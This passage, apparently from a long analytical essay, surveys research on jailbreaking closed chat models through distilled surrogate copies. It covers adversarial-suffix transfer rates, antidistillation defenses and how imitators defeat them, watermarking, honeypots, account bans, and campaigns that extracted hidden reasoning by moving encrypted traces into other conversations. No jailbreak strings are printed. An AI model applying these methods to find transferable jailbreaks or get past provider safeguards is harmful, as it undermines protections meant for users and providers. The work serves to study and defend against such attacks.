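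Transfer also depends on the attack itself. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) examines suffixes, the strings that a gradient search adds to the end of a request. In many chat models, a single direction in the activations largely controls whether the model refuses. Suffixes transferred more often when the request alone activated this direction less, and when the suffix pushed the activations further away from it. Larger shifts in other directions also went with better transfer, while similarity in meaning between requests made little difference. An attacker can look for suffixes with a stronger push on any surrogate, which may partly make up for using a mediocre copy of the target.

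### When a copy misleads its maker

An attacker can measure how well a jailbreak works on the surrogate but has to guess how well it will work on the target. If the surrogate is easier to jailbreak than the target, most of what the search finds will be useless. In Mu and colleagues' experiment, an attacker who started from Llama 2 7B Chat would have seen a 100% success rate on the surrogate and then failed on every request to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

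Refusals are especially easy to lose when copying a model. One clone of a medical language model matched its target's competence but gave unsafe output on 86% of the red-team prompts, which testers write to provoke unsafe answers. A test of medical knowledge wouldn't have revealed this. An attacker who searched for jailbreaks on that clone would learn little about the target's refusals, because the clone often answered harmful requests that the target might refuse.

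Copying refusals directly may not solve the problem, because a surrogate can apparently learn the wording of a refusal without learning when to refuse. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes training three small open models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini, using a dataset built around 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages. The training was meant to make the models safer but had the opposite effect.

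However, a copy can pick up the target's resistance from harmless answers. Angell described a role-play jailbreak that worked very well on Qwen 2.5 7B, with a strength of almost 0.9, but poorly on Llama 3.1 8B. After Qwen had trained on Llama's harmless answers and its own refusals, it began to refuse this jailbreak too. An attacker using the trained surrogate would no longer waste time trying it on Llama. This was one jailbreak, chosen from those on which the models differed most, and Angell warned against drawing wild conclusions from it.

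Angell compared the result to subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from seemingly unrelated training data. For example, a model prompted to love owls writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers also comes to love owls. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, note that the evidence for such effects has mostly been qualitative. They set out to measure them by altering two chat models to different degrees and training student models only on the altered models' harmless answers. If the effect is strong, a filter that blocks harmful questions would not stop an imitator from learning how the target handles them.

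Because refusals are fragile, a provider might try returning answers that make a copy trained on them stop refusing. Jailbreaks found on such a copy would transfer poorly to the original. But the provider would then be helping to create a capable model without safeguards, which is what AI companies say they fear most from distillation.

### Poorer answers and jailbreak transfer

No published experiment seems to have degraded a chat model's answers, trained a surrogate on them and then measured how often jailbreaks transferred to the original. Angell and colleagues, Shah and colleagues, and Mu and colleagues all trained their surrogates on the target's ordinary answers. The nearest substitute is Mu and colleagues' comparison of surrogates trained on 1,000 and 20,000 answers. Using the smaller number halved the success rate of gradient-search jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 92% to 46%, but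 left the rate for evolved jailbreaks at 80%.

Training a surrogate on fewer answers differs from training it on worse ones. A shortened reasoning trace might leave a surrogate worse at mathematics but still teach it which prompts the target treats as similar. Angell and colleagues observed an early rise in similarity, which also suggests that a surrogate quickly learns the target's general arrangement of prompts, perhaps from features of the text that a defense would have to preserve for customers. But gradient-optimized attacks may depend on finer details that even mild changes to the answers would hide.

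A useful experiment would train three copies of the same starting model on answers to the same harmless questions: one on the target's normal answers, one on its altered answers and one on another model's answers. Before the search for jailbreaks began, all three copies would need to refuse harmful requests about equally often, so that none was easier to attack. The difference in how well jailbreaks transferred to the target from the first two copies would measure the protection from altering the answers. The third copy would provide a baseline for an attacker who switches to imitating another model.

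## Can chat-model outputs be altered or watermarked to prevent imitation?

Withholding probabilities offered the best trade-off among the defenses for text classifiers, and many chat providers already do it. They still return the text, which is what customers pay for.

Noise is harder to add to text than to probabilities. A classifier can report 75% instead of 80% and still name the right topic. A chat model returns one token at each step, so a provider can alter an answer only by picking different tokens, and one wrong digit can spoil the rest of a calculation. The nearest equivalent to random noise is a higher temperature, which makes the model pick unlikely tokens more often. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues tried this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The target model's own accuracy had fallen to 20% by the time its noisy answers made the imitating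 model worse than it had been without them.

But a correct answer can take many forms, and an imitator may learn less from some than from others. Newer defenses try to use the forms that are harder to learn from.

### Choosing tokens that teach the wrong lesson

Antidistillation sampling adjusts the teacher's choice of every token. The provider doesn't know which student an imitator will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a proxy. It also chooses a loss, ℓ, that measures how badly the proxy does at some task, such as math. For each possible next token, let Δ be the change in ℓ if the proxy took one small training step on that token. A positive Δ means that the token would make the proxy worse. If p is the teacher's probability for a token and τ the temperature, the new probability is proportional to

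p^(1/τ) · e^(λΔ),

where λ sets the strength of the defense. Savani and colleagues call Δ a penalty, though it works as a bonus for harmful tokens. Here is an invented example with τ = 1:

| Next token | Teacher's probability | λΔ | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "so" | 60% | −1 | 32% |
| "thus" | 39% | 0 | 57% |
| "XML" | 1% | 2 | 11% |

It does no harm that a synonym becomes more likely than the teacher's first choice, but a nonsensical token also becomes eleven times as likely as before. Real traces contain the same mixture. In a talk on *Antidistillation Sampling*, co-author Zico Kolter described solutions that were mostly reasonable, but with XML-RPC codes appearing in a problem about middle-school students and money.

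Calculating Δ directly would mean training and retesting the proxy for every token in the vocabulary, at every step. For a small training step, however, Δ is proportional to the inner product

⟨∇ℓ, ∇log p(token)⟩,

where both gradients are with respect to the proxy's weights and p is now the proxy's probability. This is also the rate at which log p(token) changes as the weights move in the direction that makes the proxy worse at the task. So the provider prepares two copies of the proxy in advance, one moved a small distance ε in that direction and one moved the opposite way, and estimates

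Δ ≈ [log p(token; worse copy) − log p(token; better copy)] / 2ε.

A token gets a bonus if a slightly worse student would be more likely to write it. Running each copy of the proxy once estimates the bonus for every token at once. With a proxy about half the teacher's size, this roughly doubles the computation needed for an answer.

The method worked even when the student came from a different model family than the proxy. On GSM8K, lowering the teacher's accuracy from 90% to 89% lowered the student's from 65% to 56%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, lowering the teacher's accuracy by 4% lowered the student's from 52% to as low as 40%. Making imitation worthless on GSM8K required lowering the teacher's accuracy to 70%. Kolter said the method was not yet practical and expected imitators could get around it by filtering the text.

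### Imitators who clean up the text

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) confirmed Kolter's point about filters by repeating the GSM8K experiment with imitators who cleaned the altered traces before training. The traces often contained repeated passages, and deleting these recovered much of the student's lost accuracy. At the stronger settings, where imitation had left the original student worse off than no imitation at all, the cleaned text made imitation worthwhile again.

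Repeating questions also helped imitators, as averaging did with image classifiers. The three weakest settings of the defense lost nearly all their effect when imitators could send at least twice as many queries as they had questions and repeated the questions the teacher got wrong. Letting imitators supply the first word of each answer, which some providers allow, raised student accuracy by about five points.

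A provider can't easily forbid repeated questions, because its own defense forces honest customers to ask them. If a teacher gets each attempt right 70% of the time, independently, an honest customer needs an average of 1/0.7 ≈ 1.4 attempts per correct answer. Libon and colleagues limited imitators to the number of queries an honest customer would need, and at the stronger settings this was enough for an almost full recovery. The imitators could tell which answers were wrong because GSM8K comes with solutions. This would be harder for open-ended questions.

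An imitator can also give more weight to the useful traces. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) had the student estimate during training how much each trace would improve its performance on the task, and weight it accordingly. They also proposed a cheaper defense, called Product-of-Experts, which blends the teacher's probabilities with a weak proxy's:

new probability ∝ p_teacher^(1−γ) · p_proxy^γ.

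If the teacher is 90% sure of one token out of two and the proxy is undecided, then with γ = 0.65 the blend picks that token only 68% of the time. On GSM8K the two defenses compared as follows:

| Defense | Teacher's accuracy | Student's, equal weights | Student's, adaptive weights | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
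| Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

Antidistillation sampling lowers the student's score by 23 points when the imitator treats all traces alike, but by 5 when the imitator weights them. It also lowers the teacher's score by 5 points. These imitators sent no extra queries and rewrote nothing, so Allouah and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound on what a determined imitator could recover.

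In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained the student further with reinforcement learning, without editing the altered traces. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely. Students that had first learned from mildly altered traces ended up doing almost as well as students that had learned from normal ones, although the alteration had cut the teacher's accuracy by 30% in relative terms. Only a setting that cut the teacher's accuracy by 86% did lasting damage to the student. The models were tiny, with 1.5 billion parameters for the teacher and half a billion for the student, but rival laboratories commonly follow imitation with reinforcement learning anyway.

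Subtler alterations might be harder for an imitator to notice and delete. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues (2026) change only a few influential parts of each trace.

### Retraining the last layer and rewriting the reasoning

Some later defenses keep the teacher's accuracy almost intact. In *DOGe*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) retrain only the teacher's last layer, which converts its internal activations into token probabilities. They train it to give correct answers and, in the reasoning before the answer, to produce probabilities unlike those of small proxy models. The resulting reasoning tends to contain expressions of doubt and redundant checks. For one 7-billion-parameter teacher, accuracy on four benchmarks changed by +1.5 to −2.4 points, while a small Gemma student lost 20 to 39 points.

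The paper describes the comparison in two ways, as a student of the undefended teacher and as a student with no imitation, so it's unclear how much of the drop in performance comes from losing the benefit of imitation and how much is further damage. The results are also sensitive to the strength of the defense, since roughly tripling it brought both the teacher's and the student's performance close to zero. The main experiments don't include an adaptive attacker.

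*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to rewrite each reasoning trace before the customer sees it. A third model proposes instructions for the rewriter, and the provider keeps those that harm proxy students most. The best instructions cut student accuracy by up to 61.3%, to below 20% on both GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of problems. The teacher's accuracy rose because the rewriter corrected some of its mistakes. But the rewriter was much larger than the teacher (120 billion parameters versus 7 billion), and a company protecting its best model has no better model to correct it.

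Ma and colleagues tested two adaptive imitators, one that paraphrased the traces and one that gave more weight to the most informative steps. Both ended up with worse students than an imitator who used the rewritten traces as they were. This is a better result than antidistillation sampling achieved, but neither imitator tried adding reinforcement learning afterwards or training on only the final answers, which the rewriter is supposed to keep correct. Allouah and colleagues examined the method and found that rewriting can also make traces less useful to readers.

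*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) evaluated nine defense configurations on three benchmarks and found that most gave limited protection against even the simplest imitator.

### Wasting the imitator's queries

Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, leave the teacher's answers intact and try to make the imitator ask useless questions. For each of several professional fields, they prepared a honeypot of about 1,500 true facts with no practical use, such as details of the old theory that bodily humors cause disease. When a session looks like an attempt at imitation, the system adds a sentence to its answers that mentions one of these topics. Some imitators choose their next questions from names in earlier answers, so they ask about that topic, and each answer from the honeypot points to more topics inside it.

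The target was GPT-4.1, and the main measure was fidelity, or agreement with the target. After 500 queries, average fidelity across five benchmarks was 37.8% with the honeypot and 44.0% without it. On medical exam questions, it was 54.1% with the honeypot and 62.3% without it. Doubling the queries to 1,000 raised the 54.1% only to 57.2%, so on these questions the honeypot more than doubled the number of queries needed to reach 62.3%.

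The trap depends on the imitator responding to the bait. When an imitator split the 500 queries across 20 sessions, the system recognized each session too late, and agreement fell by only 1.1 points (standard deviation 1.4). Dai and Dong also report that the defense has almost no effect on an imitator with a fixed list of questions, which is what Angell and colleagues used to train their surrogates.

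### A worse student may still be a good surrogate

The main measurements for these defenses were as follows:

| Defense | Student capability | Fidelity | Representation similarity | Jailbreak transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation sampling | yes | no | no | no |
| Product-of-Experts | yes | no | no | no |
| Retrained last layer (DOGe) | yes | no | no | no |
| Rewritten traces | yes | no | no | no |
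| Honeypot | yes | yes | no | no |

As with image classifiers, a less accurate copy isn't necessarily a worse surrogate, partly because the defenses aren't designed to make it one. Suppose a student has two weights, one that controls its arithmetic and one that controls which prompts it treats as alike. Training on a normal trace moves the weights in the direction (1, 1), toward better arithmetic and toward the target's way of grouping prompts. Training on an altered trace moves them in the direction (−1, 1), so the student gets worse at arithmetic but learns the target's grouping just as fast. Real weights don't separate this cleanly, and damage to one ability may affect others, but antidistillation sampling controls only the part of the update that affects its chosen loss.

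In Savani and colleagues' experiments, the student's loss on the altered traces fell during training, while its loss on other reasoning traces rose. The student was learning to imitate the teacher, and the trained model was bad at math.

DOGe moves the teacher's probabilities away from those of a typical small model, while Product-of-Experts moves them closer. Both make students less accurate, but they are unlikely to have the same effect on how closely a student resembles the target. My guess is that Product-of-Experts is more promising against jailbreaks, because it removes some of what distinguishes the teacher from other models, regardless of the subject.

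A more practical problem is that most of these defenses alter reasoning traces, while the surrogates in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* learned from ordinary replies. Someone imitating a model to find jailbreaks needs replies typical of the target, not hard problems or correct solutions to them. A provider could make its ordinary replies untypical only by changing the product it sells.

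A defense could also fail to protect a company's capabilities and still make it harder to use a copy to find jailbreaks that work on the target. Training on strange text could weaken a surrogate's refusals, so that the search finds jailbreaks the target resists. And some of the repairs that defeat these defenses may not help an attacker find jailbreaks. Reinforcement learning, for example, restores a student's math by rewarding its own solutions, which need not make it more like the target.

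Savani and colleagues point out that a provider can choose the loss to cover almost any ability it wants to keep from students. The provider has the activations of both the proxy and the target, so it could perhaps choose a loss that measures how differently they arrange the same prompts, though no one seems to have tried this. The rule would then favor tokens that push students away from the target's representations. The nearest-neighbor score used for jailbreaks changes in jumps, so the provider would need a smoother substitute.

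### Marks that pass from teacher to student

*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Kirchenbauer et al., 2026) uses the same penalty for a different purpose, to choose tokens that make a student model absorb a watermark more readily.

A common kind of watermark uses a secret key and the last few tokens to label half of the vocabulary "green" before each new token, and the model slightly favors green tokens. The text looks normal to a reader, but someone with the key can count the green tokens. An unmarked text of 1,600 tokens would have about 800 green ones, with a standard deviation of 20. A count of 880, or 55%, is four standard deviations higher, and chance would produce a count that high in about one in 30,000 unmarked texts.

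A student trained on such text picks up some of the preference. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) developed ways to detect this trace, which they call radioactivity. The tester gives the suspect model some text and uses the key to check whether its next-token predictions favor green tokens more than expected by chance. The tester has to leave out tokens that already appear in the text, because the model may be copying them.

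The signal can be very strong. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) cites tests in which the probability of such a preference arising by chance was below 10⁻³⁰, even though the test prompts were not in the training data. *TextSeal* (2026) found that three different watermarks in a teacher's reasoning traces were all detectable in the student trained on them.

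An imitator can try to remove the watermark from the text before training or from the student model afterwards. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* points out that earlier removal methods, such as paraphrasing a text or translating it into another language and back, were meant to clean texts, not models. More targeted methods require the imitator to know which type of watermark the provider uses.

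Ma and colleagues tested removal on a different kind of mark. Their rewriter plants an arbitrary association between two terms in 10% of the traces, and a student that has learned it gives the second term when a prompt mentions the first. With five test questions, they recognized an 8-billion-parameter Llama student every time, without false alarms. They recognized a smaller Llama student 55% of the time with five questions and 99% with twenty. In the same comparison, a green-token watermark went undetected in both students even with twenty questions, probably because twenty answers contain too little text for a statistical test.

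The planted association survived three attempts at removal. One imitator deleted the text around every equals sign, where the association appeared, and another paraphrased everything, which made the association easier to detect. The third used CDG-KD, a 2025 method designed to remove statistical watermarks, so it had little to remove here. All three attempts also made the students worse at math. Ma and colleagues conclude that an imitator can't remove the association without destroying the reasoning it wanted to copy. That may hold for math, where the text around equals signs is essential, but an imitator collecting ordinary conversation could delete such text without losing much. The tests also covered only imitators who copy a single model and don't know what the planted association is.

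### An attacker who keeps the surrogate private

Unlike their other defense, which is meant to make a student model learn less, Ma and colleagues want their watermark to let a student learn as well from marked traces as from unmarked ones. A surrogate trained on marked text should therefore imitate the target about as closely as one trained on unmarked text, and jailbreaks found on it should transfer about as often. Some watermarks do reduce quality. In Ma and colleagues' comparison, two statistical watermarks lowered the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K from 89% to around 70%. To the extent that watermarks reduce quality, they act as a perturbation and give customers worse outputs.

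Otherwise a watermark can only deter imitation. It could deter a company that sells or releases its copy, because the provider can test the copy for the watermark and publish the result or go to court. If this discouraged companies from releasing distilled models, attackers would have fewer surrogates to download.

An attacker looking for jailbreaks has no reason to release the surrogate. They can keep it on their own computer, where the provider can't query it, so they don't need to remove the watermark. The provider sees only the finished jailbreak, which is too short to carry much evidence. If the surrogate picked green tokens 55% of the time, a 20-token jailbreak would contain 11 of them on average, compared with 10 by chance. Even that difference may not appear, because a gradient search chooses tokens for their effect on the loss, not for how likely the surrogate is to write them.

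A leak or a police search could still expose a private surrogate, and a watermark would then help prove where it came from. But the attacker would probably have used the jailbreaks by then.

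## Can rate limits and account bans keep surrogates poor?

A provider can try to stop an imitator from collecting enough answers, instead of altering them. Rate limits cap how many requests an account can send in a given time, and bans cut the account off. How well either works depends on how many answers a surrogate needs. A surrogate used to find jailbreaks seems to need only a tiny fraction of the number that rival companies have collected.

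### How many accounts a surrogate takes

The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February 2026 came mostly from MiniMax, with over 13 million, and Moonshot, with over 3.4 million. Spread evenly over about 24,000 accounts, the total comes to

16,000,000 / 24,000 ≈ 667 exchanges per account.

At that rate, collecting the 52,000 answers behind each of Angell and colleagues' surrogates would take

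52,000 / 667 ≈ 78 accounts,

or about one in 300 of those Anthropic found.

This assumes that all accounts were equally active, that every exchange yields one usable answer, and that imitating a frontier model takes no more answers than imitating the much smaller open models in that experiment. The accounts were certainly not equally active. Moonshot used hundreds of them. If that means fewer than 1,000, each sent at least 3,400 requests on average, and 16 such accounts would be enough. A frontier model may take more answers to imitate, but fewer might also be enough, since similarity leveled off early in the experiment.

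The faster a provider bans accounts, the more of them an imitator needs:

| Answers from each account before a ban | Accounts needed for 52,000 answers |
|---|---|
| 3,400 | 16 |
| 667 | 78 |
| 100 | 520 |
| 4 | 13,000 |

The last row is close to a real case. In CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), Derek Johnson describes a campaign that OpenAI first noticed on July 1. On July 24 and 25, OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four each. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the campaign. At four prompts each, they could have sent 60,000. These users wanted the models' hidden reasoning, but an organization with that many accounts could also collect 52,000 ordinary answers, which most individuals couldn't do.

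An individual may not need fake accounts, though. Collecting 52,000 answers in 30 days takes about 72 requests an hour, which a business with a busy customer-service bot could easily exceed. If answers averaged, say, 300 tokens and the provider charged $10 per million tokens, the answers would cost $156. A limit of 1,000 requests a day would stretch the work to 52 days, and by then the provider might have replaced the model. But the limit would also turn away many ordinary business customers.

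Libon and colleagues distinguish an imitator's query budget (how many requests they can send) from their data budget (how many different prompts they have). Rate limits and bans restrict only the query budget. Someone copying a model's coding skills also needs many good coding problems, which are expensive to write. But the public Alpaca instructions were enough for a surrogate, so the data budget is hardly an obstacle there.

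### Finding accounts that work together

Anthropic linked accounts through their IP addresses, request metadata and other shared infrastructure. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, used the same payment methods and sent synchronized traffic. Tens of thousands of variations on a prompt asking for careful data analysis look suspicious when they come from hundreds of accounts, even if each prompt looks innocent on its own.

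Bans alone didn't end these campaigns, because the companies bought access from resellers who replaced banned accounts with new ones. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the imitators' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic responded partly by tightening identity checks for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, which the imitators had exploited most often to get access.

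Detection has since become faster. Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts by October, some within two hours of their first attempt, 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. OpenAI tightened its signup controls and network monitoring after the July campaign. It now bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation, according to DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), a machine-written news summary.

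Nobody can collect answers through a banned account, so bans should hinder people building surrogates as well as people copying capabilities. But the accounts to ban are hard to find. Anthropic's main clues are huge volume, repetitive prompts and a focus on the most valuable skills. Someone who sends 52,000 varied everyday instructions through a few dozen unconnected accounts would show few of these signs.

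### Keeping the reasoning hidden

The companies' other measures mainly protect reasoning traces, including the encrypted ones that customers send back to continue a conversation. OpenAI says the people behind the July campaign moved encrypted reasoning into other conversations and got the model to write it out there, without breaking the encryption. OpenAI has since closed this loophole.

One remedy is to bind each reasoning trace to its conversation. Suppose a customer asks for a weekend plan in Rome, receives an answer, then changes "Rome" to "Paris" in the original message and resubmits the conversation. The old reasoning no longer matches the messages before it. O'Shei explains that OpenAI's software now drops the reasoning in such cases, so nobody can rewrite the start of a conversation to make the model reveal its earlier reasoning. Anthropic goes further for some models. API accounts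 created after August 31, 2026 can't edit the conversation history at all, older models can't read newer models' traces, and only the organization that made a request to Claude Sonnet 5.5 can use the resulting reasoning.

Both companies also use classifiers to detect attempts to extract reasoning. Anthropic's works in two stages and blocks requests that ask for earlier reasoning in a disguised form. OpenAI's classifiers also check the instructions its models send to outside tools, since a model could leak its reasoning there without showing it in the answer.

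In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier requests succeeded 54.0% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need 500 attempts per success instead of about two. The 60,000 prompts that 15,000 users might have sent would yield 120 successes instead of 32,400. DoNews reports that the success rate for extracting reasoning about the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. These rates apply only to the methods OpenAI tried, and an adaptive attacker would look for others.

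### Ordinary answers remain available

Anthropic's estimate that distillers now harvest 90 to 99% less data also concerns reasoning. *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, quotes the company's measure as "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers." A distiller could lose 99% of those tokens and still collect as many final answers as before, so applying the reduction to all 16 million exchanges probably overstates how much it would hinder someone building a surrogate.

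Protecting reasoning traces makes sense if the aim is to stop others from copying capabilities. In an Anthropic test that 许 describes, a student trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full traces solved 80.4% of the real software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 71.8% for a student trained on summaries. The advantage may not last, since Javaheri and colleagues found that after further reinforcement learning, students with access only to summaries and final answers did about as well as those trained on full traces. But exact traces still had an advantage in OpenAI's own test, which included light reinforcement learning, so the effect may depend on the task and the amount of training.

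Training on ordinary replies alone made Angell and colleagues' surrogates more similar to their targets, so I infer that measures protecting only the reasoning would have made little or no difference to that experiment. Nobody seems to have tested this on a closed model. Hidden reasoning might matter more for a target that reasons at length about whether to refuse, because the answers used to train a surrogate would include the refusal but not what led to it.

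### What a monitor can learn from queries

Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) note in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* that PRADA, the detector for image classifiers, doesn't work against imitators who send only natural images. A better detector might catch some of them, but there is a theoretical limit to what any detector can guarantee.

In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, Karchmer (2023) studied defenses that try to detect imitation from the distribution of a client's queries. Such a defense is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches imitators and stops them from copying the model. Karchmer proved that no efficient defense of this kind can be both complete and sound for every model that can be represented by a reasonably small decision tree,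 which reaches its answer through a series of simple questions about the input. The proof assumes that Learning Parity with Noise, a well-known problem in cryptography, is as hard as most cryptographers believe.

In that problem, someone holds a secret string of bits, say 1011. They draw random strings and report whether each has an even or odd number of 1s in the places where the secret has a 1. For 1101, those places hold 1, 0 and 1, so the report is "even." If every report is true, simple algebra recovers the secret from a small number of reports. If some are false at random, nobody knows an efficient way to recover a long secret, and the reports look like coin flips to anyone without the secret.

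Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in *Covert Learning*, had used the parity problem to hide what a learner is trying to find out. They wanted, among other things, to let a laboratory outsource experiments, such as those in drug design, without revealing its research to the contractor. The learner disguises useful queries as random ones and keeps a secret that lets it learn from the answers. A monitor that could reliably tell these queries from random ones could also solve the parity problem. Karchmer used the same idea to build an attack that evades any monitor the theorem covers.

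The theorem makes it unlikely that anyone will find a general guarantee based on queries alone, but it doesn't mean that every real detector will fail. Chat models are very different from small decision trees, and nobody has shown how to disguise a set of ordinary English questions this way. Anthropic also had clues other than the questions, such as shared payment methods. A provider could also give up completeness and accept that it will sometimes block honest customers.

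A strict cap on the number of answers still works against disguised queries, because the imitator has to send enough of them. *OML* (2024), a proposal for distributing models while their owners keep control over them, gives a formula for such a cap. To prevent a copy with an error rate of ε, the owner must release fewer than

N = c · (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

answers, where d measures the model's complexity, δ is the accepted chance of failure and c is a constant. Because ε is squared, a provider that wants to prevent copies with 20% error can release only a sixteenth as many answers as one that worries only about copies with 5% error. Image experiments suggest that even crude surrogates can produce attacks that transfer, so a provider worried about attacks would need the stricter cap. The formula can't supply an actual number for a chat model, and a surrogate that starts as a capable chat model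 has much less to learn than one that starts from nothing.

### Making queries cost more

A provider could also leave the number of queries unlimited but make customers do more computation for suspicious ones. Dziedzic and colleagues require the customer's computer to solve a puzzle before it can read an answer. The computer has to find text that, when added to a given string and run through a scrambling function, produces a result starting with k zeros. This takes about 2ᵏ attempts on average, which is about 1,000 for 10 zeros and about a million for 20. The provider can check the solution with a single calculation.

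The puzzles get harder as a customer's queries reveal more than an ordinary customer's would. To estimate how much a query reveals, the provider trains many models on separate parts of its data (250 in the digit experiment) and has them vote on the answer. The answer reveals little about any one part of the data when nearly all the models agree, and more when they disagree.

On handwritten digits, the results were:

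| Who sent the queries | Number of queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Clone accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer with digit images | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 84 seconds | 98.4% |
| Imitator with unrelated photographs | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 5.9 hours | 98.7% |
| Imitator using Papernot and colleagues' method | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 91 seconds | 81.4% |
| Imitator with digit images and a more efficient training method | 8,000 | 59 seconds | 67 seconds | 99.5% |

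The puzzles slowed the imitator that used unrelated photographs almost 300-fold. But the imitator that used ordinary digit images waited no longer than a customer and made the most accurate copy. Papernot and colleagues' method, designed for finding attacks that transfer, was also slowed only a little. Dziedzic and colleagues point out that its copy was much less accurate, at 81.4%, but that is about the accuracy of the surrogate whose altered images fooled MetaMind's classifier 84% of the time. On photographs of house numbers, though, the puzzles made the method nearly eight times slower.

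Dziedzic and colleagues did not test chat models. If their results carried over to them, someone sending everyday instructions would resemble the imitator who used digit images and face almost no extra burden. Splitting the queries among many accounts could also keep each account's total low. To prevent this, they suggest setting the burden for each query separately, but leave that to future work.

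Anthropic sets stricter usage limits for accounts that repeatedly try to extract reasoning, and since September 24, 2026 it has charged for requests that its most precise safeguards block. This makes trial and error more expensive for people who trigger the safeguards, but someone asking harmless questions to train a surrogate has no reason to trigger them.

### What legitimate users pay

Anthropic says its classifier's false-positive rate is below 0.1%. If that is a share of honest requests, the classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 1,000 in every million. If those million requests came alongside 100 real attempts to extract reasoning, and the classifier caught them all, up to 91% of the blocked requests would still come from honest customers.

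Anthropic charges for blocked requests only where a safeguard's false-positive rate is below that 0.1%, so the average customer would pay very little for answers they never received. The false positives probably aren't spread evenly, though. A developer who often asks a model to explain how it reached an answer is more likely to be blocked and billed than someone asking for recipes. Other developers have to change software that edits earlier parts of a conversation.

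Less visible reasoning may be the larger drawback. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need to see them when a model works on its own for long periods. Traces aren't always reliable, but they are often the first sign that a model has stopped following instructions, and they let someone step in before it, for example, deletes the wrong files. If hiding traces does little to stop jailbreaks found on surrogates, preventing jailbreaks is a weak reason to hide them from customers. Providers may still have other good reasons, such as keeping rivals from copying dangerous capabilities.

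Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of distillers' traffic. At 300 tokens per answer, training a surrogate on 52,000 answers takes about 16 million tokens, so one trillion tokens would be enough for more than 60,000 surrogates. A provider can therefore turn away a large amount of traffic and still miss the small amount needed to train a surrogate.

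Anthropic has urged other developers to adopt similar defenses, because imitators can otherwise move to a less protected model. Attackers looking for jailbreaks may also be able to train a surrogate on a less protected model and use it to attack a different one. Shah and colleagues used surrogates trained on Claude's answers to attack ChatGPT.

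## Do attackers need an imitation at all?

An attacker can ignore closed models' answers and search for jailbreaks on a chat model that anyone can download. Such attacks set the baseline transfer, which defenses against imitation cannot directly lower. In tests against leading closed models, text attacks developed on public models have succeeded anywhere from almost never to nearly half the time, depending largely on the kind of attack. Some attacks with altered images have succeeded even more often.

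### The first universal suffixes

Public models looked like enough in 2023. Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used a gradient search on Vicuna to find suffixes that would make it answer many different harmful requests, and called such suffixes universal. For one suffix they also used Guanaco, another open chat model. They then added the suffixes to 388 new requests and sent them to commercial models:

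| What they sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| With a suffix from Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| With a suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

Without training a surrogate, an attacker who tried four suffixes got GPT-3.5 to comply with most requests, GPT-4 and Claude 1 with nearly half, and Claude 2 with almost none.

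Transfer to the targets rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, although the suffixes still worked well on the surrogates. Zou and colleagues saw signs of overfitting, in which the suffixes come to depend on quirks of the surrogates that the targets don't share.

### Was Vicuna already an imitation?

Zou and colleagues suggested a reason why the GPT models did so badly. Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers, which made it a kind of copy of GPT-3.5, and attacks on image classifiers often transfer much better between a model and its copy than between unrelated models. If that explains the results, the 34.3% is the transfer rate from an imitation that someone else had built and given away, and not a true baseline for attacks without an imitation.

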